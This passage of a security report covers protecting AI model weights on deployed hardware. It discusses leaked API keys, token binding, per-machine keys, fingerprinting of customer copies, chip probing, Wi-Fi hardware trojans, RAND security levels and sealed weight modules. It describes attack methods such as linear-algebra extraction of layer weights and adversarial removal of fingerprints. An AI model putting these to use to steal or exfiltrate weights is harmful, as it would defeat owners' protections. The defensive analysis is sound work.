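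Li's own figures don't support the $50,000 estimate well. The equipment costs $500,000 to $2 million, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent, and the work takes three to six months. $50,000 pays for only five to ten days of rental. Sixty days would cost at least $300,000, excluding the experts' pay. The claimed 25-fold increase is also unreliable, because the paper's figure for the cost of ordinary software theft varies from nothing to $2,000.

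Physical reverse engineering could therefore cost much more than Li suggests, but an attacker may have cheaper options. Li concedes that power analysis might make the weights easier to extract, because fixed weights affect the chip's power use in the same way every time. Defending against this with masking and added noise would increase the chip's size and power use by 10–20%.

Li's security analysis omits an attack through the link to the host computer. In the proposed design for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the host sends the first layer a list of 4,096 numbers and receives two sets of results, each the product of that list and a fixed table of weights. An attacker can recover both tables without a laboratory by sending about 4,096 well-chosen inputs and solving linear equations, as with a split model. Together the tables hold about 34 million weights, or 0.5% of the model. Deeper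 layers would be harder to recover because their inputs come partly from inside the chip.

The chip has not been built. Li tested the idea on an FPGA with a tiny network of 16,384 weights. The fixed-weight version needed more than three times the FPGA's logic capacity, while a conventional version used 21% of that capacity. Li also says a 1.1-billion-parameter model would fit on 520 square millimetres of silicon, but calculates that the weights alone would take up 528 square millimetres, or 850 with wiring and control circuits.

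Every copy of the chip would contain the same weights, so an attacker would have to reverse-engineer only one. The owner couldn't respond with a new key or an update, and would have to manufacture and distribute new chips.

### Captured devices

A captured drone or robot that uses a design like Tessera still has the private key in its fuses, so whoever captures it can switch it on, run the model and spend as long as they like attacking the chip. The owner could instead load the model key before each mission and keep it only in memory that needs constant power. A device captured after its battery ran out would then contain only encrypted weights, provided the key had completely faded from memory.

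But the device would also lose its model if it restarted during a mission, and a drone that needs the model to fly might crash. A small battery-backed memory for the key would let the device recover its model after a brief restart, but would also keep the key available to a captor for longer. The memory would therefore need tamper sensors like those of a hardware security module.

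## How can one broken machine be kept from exposing everything?

A machine can't run a model without the weights, but it often doesn't need to hold the passwords for the outside services it uses. Most of these passwords are API keys, strings of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it has permission. A service usually accepts the key from anyone who sends it, so a thief who copies it from one device can use it anywhere. If a manufacturer puts the same key in every device, one copy gives the thief access to everything the devices could reach.

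### Keys left in products and servers

Rabbitude, a group of hackers and developers, reports in its *security disclosure 1* that it gained access to the source code behind the Rabbit r1, a pocket AI assistant, on 16 May 2024. The code contained keys for four outside services. The most powerful key was for ElevenLabs, which turned the assistant's answers into speech. Anyone with that key could read every answer that any r1 had given, change the r1's answers, or disable every r1.

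The group went public on 25 June. To prove its access, it emailed 404 Media from Rabbit's internal addresses, according to the site's *Researchers Prove Rabbit AI Breach By Sending Email to Us as Admin*. By then, the keys had stayed valid for 40 days after outsiders found them. Rabbitude claimed that the company already knew and had done nothing. Rabbit (2024) said it learned of the problem on 25 June and replaced the keys, which briefly interrupted service. It also found other secrets that its staff had stored badly, but by 27 June it had found no sign that anyone had stolen customer data. Rabbit later blamed an employee for the leak. A member of the group replied, in 404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach Not Caused by a Breach*, that the keys should never have been in the code.

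Rabbit's keys came from the company's own files, but researchers also find keys by studying products. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre analysed the firmware of Unitree's Go1 robot dog and recovered a key for the remote-access service that every Go1 connects to. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* reports that the key let them list all connected robots and connect to any of them. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) adds that outsiders could watch the robots' cameras without logging in, and could take full control of any robot that still had its default password.

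Unitree cancelled the key two days after the formal report, according to *CVE-2025-2894*, the notice from AHA!, the security group that published the flaw. But a researcher had publicly pointed out the problem more than a year earlier, in December 2023, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

A key can also become more dangerous after a product ships. Many Android apps contain Google keys that developers had long treated as harmless identifiers for services such as Google Maps. When a developer turned on the Gemini AI service for a project, every key in that project gained access to Gemini. In April 2026 the security company CloudSEK reported 32 such keys in 22 apps with more than 500 million users, according to ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026). PointGuard AI's *Hardcoded Android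 Keys Opened Gemini to Anyone on the Wire*, a summary by a security vendor, lists unexpected bills from $15,400 to about $128,000 and says researchers could reach audio recordings from one app's users.

Some apps contain keys that were always dangerous to expose. Oversecured's *That AI you confide in may be an open book* describes a chatbot app that includes an OpenAI key and a private key for a Google Cloud account. Anyone who downloads the app can extract both with a standard tool.

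Inference servers can leak keys too. In May 2026, researchers at Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. A malformed model file could make Ollama read past the file's data and copy adjacent memory into a new model, which an attacker could upload elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) describes the attack as hypothetical, but lists API keys and other users' conversations among the data at risk. More than 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). Even without such a flaw, a key in a program's memory can end up in a crash dump.

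### Keeping the real key off the machine

A broker is a server that holds the real key and makes calls on behalf of the devices. For a voice assistant, it would work like this:

1. The device identifies itself to the broker with its own credential.
2. It asks for a particular action, such as turning a sentence into speech.
3. The broker checks that this device may do that and hasn't used up its daily quota.
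4. The broker adds the real key, calls the speech service and returns the result.

Someone who opens the device finds only that device's credential. They can use it to request speech, but not to read other users' history or delete voices. The broker can block the device without affecting other devices.

A broker adds a delay and another server that can fail. It can also see users' data, and an attacker who breaks into it gets the real keys. One user of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, argued that storing a product's OpenAI key on the device was better for privacy, because messages didn't pass through the manufacturer's servers. Another replied that anyone could then use the key at the manufacturer's expense. The second argument is stronger, since a shared key can also expose other users' data.

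Large transfers, such as a robot's video, are impractical to send through a broker, so the broker can instead give the robot a token that expires in ten minutes and only allows uploads to one folder. A thief who copies the token can use it only until it expires, but a thief who still has the robot can keep requesting new tokens until the broker blocks the robot.

The receiving service also has to check what each token permits. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, February 2026) describes a software engineer who extracted the token from his own DJI robot vacuum. The token was meant to prove that he owned that one device, but DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000, which made a credential for one machine as dangerous as a shared key.

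### Tokens that work on only one machine

A thief can't use a copied token elsewhere if the service also requires proof of a private key that the thief doesn't have. The device can generate this key inside a TPM or another security chip, which signs with it on request and never exports it. Two internet standards describe how to tie a token to such a key.

RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS, in which the client as well as the server presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key:

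1. The device connects to a token service and presents its certificate.
2. The token service issues a token that contains a hash of that certificate.
3. The device connects to the outside service with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The outside service hashes the certificate from the connection and rejects the token if the two hashes differ.

Tying a token to a TLS certificate is awkward if a separate machine handles the service's TLS connections, because that machine has to pass on the certificate details reliably. RFC 9449 avoids this problem with DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). For each request, the device signs a short statement that includes the request's address and type, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature against the public key the token is tied to. Someone who intercepts a statement can't use it for a different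 request, and a service that remembers the unique numbers can reject a repeat.

Neither standard requires a security chip. If software stores the private key in an ordinary file, a thief can copy the key along with the token.

Even with a chip, an attacker who controls the device can have it sign whatever they want. They could also collect signed statements with future dates and use them after losing access to the device. RFC 9449 lets the service prevent this by supplying a fresh random value that each statement must include. But while the attacker has the device, their requests look the same as legitimate ones. The chip still helps because the attacker can't copy the credential and sell it, has to keep the device running and connected, and loses access when the owner blocks that one device. A quota limits what they can do before then.

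### One machine in a thousand

Model keys benefit from the same separation. In the chain of wrapped keys, each machine can have its own private key at the top, so that a key stolen from one machine can't unwrap anything meant for another. The blockchain Secret Network lacked this separation, so an attack on one machine exposed the master key for all of them.

If each machine has its own wrapping key but all of those keys protect the same model key, an attacker who breaks into one machine can decrypt the weight files on all the others. The owner can avoid this by encrypting the weights under a different model key for each machine, but then has to prepare and deliver a separate terabyte file to each one. Many owners might reasonably settle for one file per customer.

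Suppose an owner has 1,000 machines in the field, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of falling to an attacker, independently of the others. The chance that at least one falls within a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If all the machines share one key, that first success exposes the key for all 1,000, so the expected number of machines with an exposed key is about 632. With separate keys, the expected number is one. The difference for the owner after one machine falls is as follows:

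| | One shared key | A separate key for each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted logs and credentials the attacker can read, given the files | From all 1,000 machines | From one machine |
| Machines that need a new key | 1,000 | One |
| Next version of the model | Exposed until every machine has a new key | Safe once the owner blocks the machine |
| Current version of the weights | Exposed | Exposed |

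Leases can limit how long a stolen machine is useful. A lease is permission to use a key for a limited time, such as 24 hours, after which the machine has to pass attestation again. If the owner learns of a theft and refuses the next renewal, the machine's software erases the model key and weights within a day. The software needs a reliable measure of time, or the operator could extend the lease by turning back the clock. A robot that works out of network range needs a lease as long as its mission, which gives a captor more time to use the model.

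A lease works only if the machine's software enforces it, so an attacker who has already copied the key or the weights can keep using them after the lease expires. Revoking the machine's access has the same limitation, because it only stops future requests.

The key service can also limit how many keys it releases each day. If each of the 1,000 machines restarts twice a month, it would normally release about 67 keys a day, so it could stop at 200 and alert its staff. This would interrupt a thief using forged attestation reports to collect keys for many machines. It would also keep most of the machines offline after a widespread power cut, so the owner needs a safe way to raise the limit, such as requiring two people to approve the change.

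### Why separate keys don't contain the weights

The last row of the table is the same in both columns because every machine decrypts the same model, so an attacker needs to open only one. In the example, the model has a 63% chance of being exposed within a year, whichever arrangement the owner uses. Using 100 machines instead of 1,000 reduces that chance to about 10%.

Two well-known leaks show how quickly a single copy can spread, although neither involved breaking into hardware. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). The French company Mistral blamed another leak on an employee of one of its early customers.

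### Marking each customer's copy

An owner who changes the weights slightly differently for each customer may be able to tell whose copy leaked. These marks have to survive fine-tuning (further training on new data) and quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits), which many customers do for ordinary reasons. They also have to survive attempts by customers to remove them by comparing or combining their copies.

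One method trains the model to give unusual answers to secret prompts, so the owner can test a suspicious online service by sending it those prompts. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) ranked the possible next words for each prompt by probability, set aside the most likely ones that together made up 80% of the probability, and chose one of the next three. The answer is uncommon but plausible, so learning it does little harm to the model. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 24,576 of these prompt-answer pairs without a significant loss in performance. In a version with 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived fine-tuning.

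If every customer had different prompts, a few could compare their models' answers and avoid any question on which the models disagreed. The researchers therefore gave each prompt to a random 24.3% of the copies. With 2,048 prompts, the number that three colluding customers would all have is about

2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29

The three colluders' models give the same marked answer to these prompts, so comparing the models reveals nothing. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about seven of the 29. In tests with 2,048 copies and enough prompts, the owner almost always identified at least one of three colluders.

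These results assume that the colluders pass on an answer when all their models agree, but a thief who runs the service can alter the answers. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten marking schemes against such a thief, who knew each method but not the secret prompts. The model gives memorised answers unusually high probability, so the thief can detect them and block the most likely words. Such attacks, combined with filters for strange prompts, hid 94–100% of the marks in nine of the schemes and 65% in the tenth, while the model stayed useful to ordinary users. The schemes that failed completely included Nasery's.

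So did the one in *FPEdit* (2025), which had reported near-perfect survival after quantisation. Its marks also survived when the marked model was blended 8:2 with an unmarked one, but only 58% remained at 7:3. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its marks survived quantisation and, in most models, fine-tuning. Such tests show that ordinary use won't erase a mark, but they are weak evidence that it would stay detectable if a thief tried to hide it.

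### Reading a mark from stolen weights

The owner has a better chance with the stolen weights themselves, which a court might order a suspect to hand over. Liu and colleagues designed marks for mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, or experts. The owner trains a set of small weight changes once and gives each customer a different combination. With a code of 16 digits that can each take four values, 64 changes are enough for

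4¹⁶ ≈ 4.3 billion

different codes. Marking a new copy took between 0.6 and 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer for the two models they timed. To identify a leaked copy, the owner compares its weights with the unmarked original, or uses secret prompts and observes which experts the router chooses. The same prompts also affect the model's answers, so the owner can try to read the code through an online service.

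The researchers tested this on five models with roughly 7 to 31 billion parameters. The table gives the share of code digits they could still read:

| What the thief did | With the stolen weights | With the model's answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | At least 98.8% |
| Fine-tuned the model | At least 98% | 100% |
| Reduced the marked weights to four bits | 100% | At least 84.4% |
| Removed up to half of the experts in marked layers | 100% | At least 71.1% |

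These are the designers' own results. The fine-tuning lasted only 300 short steps, so a thief with more computing power could try much harder. The marks also reduced the quality of some models. One model's accuracy on a programming test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, although the models kept 96.9% of their accuracy on average.

Colluding customers can weaken marks in the weights by averaging their copies. Suppose each customer has a two-digit code, with 12 for customer A and 30 for customer B. In the average of their copies, the owner finds half-strength changes for 1 and 3 in the first position, and for 2 and 0 in the second. But customers C and D, with codes 10 and 32, would produce the same average, so the owner can't tell which pair is guilty. Such coincidences are rarer with longer codes and more common with more customers.

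With the 16-digit code, Liu and colleagues could identify every member of a group of up to 20 among 100 customers, up to eight among 1,000, and up to five among 10,000. They also report using longer codes to identify at least one member of a group of 100, but there were only 100 customers in total, so any accusation would have been correct.

Tests on other kinds of model also suggest that owners need to plan for collusion from the start. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that ordinary marks could identify a single leaker but failed when several customers combined their copies. Marks trained to withstand averaging worked much better. With small models, *ZK-Trace* (2026) traced all 160 single copies and 712 of 720 averaged pairs without accusing an innocent customer.

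Other designs try to prevent collusion from working. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, add random noise to the unmarked parts of each copy, so that customers who compare their weights find differences everywhere and can't tell which ones are marks. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes marking image generators so that a combination of two copies doesn't work. The colluders would then have to leak one customer's copy intact, along with its mark.

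Marking works well with separate keys, because the owner already has to encrypt a different file for each customer. But a mark identifies only the customer that received the copy. It can't show whether that customer sold the weights, had a dishonest employee or was robbed, unless the owner marks each machine's copy separately. If the thief uses the weights only in private, the owner may never find a copy to examine.

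## What would stop an operator with time, money and a laboratory?

Every machine that runs a model holds the same weights, so the model's owner has to plan for the best-equipped operator who might receive one of those machines. An operator with a laboratory can open the chips as well as fit a cheap interposer. A government can alter equipment before delivery or compel the staff who look after it.

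### Reading signals inside a chip

A chip's package protects the silicon and connects it to the circuit board. In a laboratory, an attacker can remove the package and touch the wires inside with very fine needles, or use a beam of ions to cut some wires and connect others. Because silicon is transparent to infrared light, an attacker can also shine an infrared laser through the back of a chip and detect its signals from changes in the reflection.

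Both approaches have worked on chips that guard secrets. In 2010, the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had opened an Infineon security chip with a protective wire mesh and read its data with a needle. The work took him about six months. In 2017, Shahin Tajik and colleagues in Berlin used a laser microscope to read the decrypted configuration file of a commercial FPGA. They estimated that an attacker would need fewer than ten working days. Someone trying to steal encrypted weights would face a similar task.

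An H100's circuits are much smaller than that FPGA's, so a laser spot covers more of them and the signals are harder to separate. But Infineon designed its chip to resist laboratory attacks, while NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its accelerators should withstand.

| Attack | Public evidence | Shown on a data-centre accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading signals with needles or lasers | Secrets read from a security chip and an FPGA | No known example |
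| Tapping high-bandwidth memory inside the package | None known | No known example |
| Measuring power or emissions | Some weights from small NVIDIA computers | No known example |
| Altering a chip before delivery | Weights leaked by radio from a prototype | No known example |
| Bribing or compelling staff | A long history in espionage | Doesn't depend on the hardware |

The lack of public examples is only weak evidence of safety. RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also warns against judging an attack by its full price, because a state that already has the laboratory and staff pays much less for each further attack.

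### Equipment altered before delivery

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Someone at the design company or the factory could add one, and the finished chip would still have genuine keys and pass attestation.

Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues built a trojan that leaks model weights over Wi-Fi (*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, 2025). Each Wi-Fi transmission, or frame, begins with a fixed pattern that receivers use to detect the frame and synchronise with it. The trojan slightly weakens some of the frequencies in that pattern to encode the next byte of the weights. An ordinary receiver synchronises as usual and discards the pattern, but a thief with a modified receiver up to 30–50 metres away indoors can recover the byte from each frame.

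A full-sized frame and its acknowledgement take about 322 microseconds on a busy connection, so the trojan leaks about 3,100 bytes per second. The largest model in the study, a 22-megabyte image classifier, would take 1 hour 58 minutes to leak. If the signal was weak, the thief could collect nine copies over almost 18 hours and take a majority vote on each bit. The radio circuit with the trojan used only about 1% more logic than the original.

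The same rate gives very different results for other secrets:

| Secret | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | 32 bytes | 10 milliseconds |
| Image classifier in the study | 22 megabytes | 2 hours |
| Seven-billion-parameter model at four bits per weight | 3.5 gigabytes | 13 days |
| Trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight | 1 terabyte | 10 years |

A trojan like this is therefore poorly suited to stealing a large model, but very well suited to stealing its key if the attacker can connect it to the circuit that holds the key. Barbaza and colleagues note that earlier covert channels of this kind were generally used to leak keys.

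The experiment showed that the radio channel works, but it didn't show that someone could hide the whole attack in a commercial accelerator. The researchers programmed the trojan into an FPGA on a radio board. The board had no room for an AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. They calculated the leak times from an assumed frame rate. Data-centre accelerators don't have Wi-Fi, but an altered network card might hide data in its traffic in a similar way.

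Finding a trojan usually requires comparing the chip with a trusted copy of its design, which buyers rarely have. Stripping a chip layer by layer to photograph it also destroys it, so a buyer can examine only a sample this way. If an attacker has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 1,000, inspectors who examine 50 chosen at random have about a 40% chance of finding an altered one, assuming they would recognise the change. If the attacker has altered only one chip, the chance is 5%.

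### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups carrying out standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states carrying out their top-priority operations |

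Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. At SL4, the owner no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Confidential computing protects the weights in use, specialised hardware handles every external connection, and physical limits cap how fast data can leave. Guards log everyone who enters and keep unauthorised devices away. RAND calls for four independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

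RAND's security level 5 (SL5) raises the number of security layers to eight. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when in production use. The owner supervises every visitor, regularly inspects the equipment, and either buys hardware from extremely reliable suppliers or develops it internally. Engineers mathematically verify key hardware components and add noise or delays to hide side-channel signals. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules for use in machine learning.

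The experts agreed much less about these top levels than about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also mostly assumes that a foreign state is working in secret, and says companies will find it much harder to protect weights from a government that uses its powers on its own territory.

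Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning the top level, SL5, into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their preliminary draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would require tamper protection wherever an accelerator handles plaintext, including its compute cores and memory, but would let each organisation choose the mechanism. Current accelerators fall short, according to the draft. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify code. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

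Other work has extended or drawn on RAND's framework. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines a parallel set of levels for the know-how behind AI systems, which a person can sometimes reveal in a short conversation. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and on a standard for SL3. NIST also published a draft that month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the US government's call for new standards for high-security AI data centres.

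Actual security was well below the top levels at the last public estimate. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Companies don't publish their security levels, and the estimate is now more than a year old.

### A secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues describe a proposed device, called a secure weight module, that would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Users could send inputs and receive answers, but the device would have no command for reading or copying the weights. A hardware security module already protects keys this way, but a secure weight module would never have to pass the model key to a less protected server.

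A TEE's security depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system, hypervisor, drivers or general-purpose instructions. That leaves much less to check, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its commands can't release the weights. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

In Gekker and colleagues' outline, the module's memory has two strictly separate parts. One holds the weights, which the device writes once, and the other holds inputs, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections would prevent weights from moving into the second part. An independent circuit would check that the chip performs only valid operations and raise a fault if it doesn't.

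No such module exists yet, and Gekker and colleagues say the complete device is probably several years from production. The tamper protection alone needs a stricter specification than FIPS 140-3, which wasn't written with state attackers explicitly in mind. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing it would take 18 months to four years.

Even with a perfect enclosure, a customer could copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. To limit this, the module could return less information with each answer, add noise or block suspicious patterns of questions. These measures could make the model less useful to honest customers, and Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for many uses. On a hostile customer's premises, the module would have to enforce the limits itself.

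### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A tamper-sensing enclosure works best with few openings, but accelerators need thick power cables and a lot of cooling. A plug-in card that takes all its power from its slot can use at most 75 watts, while one H100 can use 700. Eight of them produce 5,600 watts of heat. If water carries it away and warms by 10 °C, the flow must be at least

5,600 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 0.13 kilograms per second

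or about eight litres a minute. The enclosure has to let the pipes through without letting a probe in. Its sensors also have to ignore the vibration and temperature changes of a normal working day.

Sealing a whole rack would leave more room for pipes and would protect the links between accelerators as well. But a rack contains more parts that can fail. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of a fault in a year. The chance of at least one fault is

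1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

for an eight-accelerator server, and about 98% for a rack with 72. Someone the owner trusts would have to open the rack for each repair, or the owner could include spare accelerators and leave the broken ones inside. Some repairs don't require opening anything, such as NVIDIA's method of switching off a faulty memory channel with fuses.

False alarms add to the work. If each of 1,000 racks has one every ten years on average, the owner will deal with about two a week. An alarm that only erases keys causes some downtime, but if a sensor in the enclosure breaks, someone may have to replace it on site.

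A cheaper alternative is a tamper-evident accelerator, with a seal or coating that shows whether anyone has opened it. It needs no battery or alarm and can't destroy its keys by mistake. But by the time the owner's inspector finds a broken seal, the operator may have had the weights for months.

Sealing a module also stops honest outsiders from examining it. A customer who sends it private data can't open it to look for a trojan. Gekker and colleagues suggest that such modules could help countries verify agreements about AI, but rival governments are unlikely to rely on a device that only one of them has inspected. Both sides could inspect the parts before the factory seals them, then choose finished modules at random to take apart.

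### Guarding the building

The other approach is to keep attackers away from ordinary hardware. Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights in buildings that follow US rules for rooms containing highly classified intelligence. The rooms have continuous walls that block radio signals, filtered power supplies and no wireless devices. At least two fully vetted people must be present at all times, and they must escort anyone else. Shielded racks further limit the signals an eavesdropper could pick up. This goes well beyond normal practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified sites, current standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic eavesdropping.

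The draft also limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. To make copying one terabyte take a year, the limit would be

10¹² ÷ 31,536,000 ≈ 31,700 bytes per second

At about four bytes of text per token, that allows roughly 8,000 tokens a second across all users, which could be enough for a research group but not for a popular public service. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits are useful or practical. The limits don't stop someone who can walk out with a disk of decrypted weights, so the building still needs guards.

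The guards are another weakness, since an attacker may bribe or threaten them. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a determined state, and suggest that governments may have to help.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple owns the model and runs the servers, and the design aims to keep users' data secret even from Apple's own staff. By Apple's account, it combines physical and technical controls:

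- During manufacturing, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects opening.
- When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again while an outside observer monitors the process. Only then does it receive a certificate, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server without one.
- At every restart, the server creates new random keys for its data storage and doesn't save the old ones. Anything it stored there before the restart becomes unreadable.
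- Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address. They carry single-use credentials that don't identify the user, so an attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to a particular server.

The last measure protects users much better than it protects weights. An attacker who controls one server in 1,000 would see about 0.1% of requests and couldn't choose whose. But if that server holds the whole model, the attacker could still copy all the weights.

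Apple designed the original system around its own chips. On servers with NVIDIA accelerators, users would also have to trust NVIDIA's firmware, factories and attestation keys. Photographs of a circuit board can show added or missing components, but not a trojan inside a chip.

### When the guards work for the attacker

Apple's physical controls make it hard for a thief, a supplier or a single dishonest employee to alter a server unnoticed, but they depend on Apple wanting them to work. If a hostile customer ran the same programme, its own staff would photograph the components, check the seals and answer the alarms. Requiring two people in the room wouldn't help, because the customer could order both of them to copy the weights.

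Hardware that erases its own keys doesn't need the operator's cooperation, so it is better suited to a customer's premises. The table compares the main options. Its costs are rough judgements because the proposals don't include prices.

| Option | Attacker it is suited to | Cost | Maturity | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU server | Remote administrators | Low | On sale | Chip makers and anyone who can reach the hardware |
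| Tamper-evident accelerator | An operator who fears being caught | Low to moderate | Seals exist, but not a standard design for accelerators | Inspectors |
| Sealed rack that erases its keys | An operator with specialised electronics | High, especially for repairs | The technology exists in small security modules | The rack's maker and repair staff |
| Secure weight module | States with laboratories, if it works as intended | Very high | Several years away | The designer, the factory and whoever manages the keys |
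| Building that meets the SL5 draft | States attacking from outside | Very high | Preliminary draft | The building's operator and staff |
| Apple's system | Outsiders, suppliers and individual employees | High | In use | Apple and its chip suppliers |

An owner could put tamper-responding hardware in a rented, locked cage in the customer's building and hire guards from a neutral company to control access. The customer would supply power and a network connection but couldn't enter alone. The guards wouldn't stop a customer or government willing to use force, but they could trigger an erasure and delay the intruder while it ran. A few seconds could be enough to erase the keys and clear the accelerators' memory.
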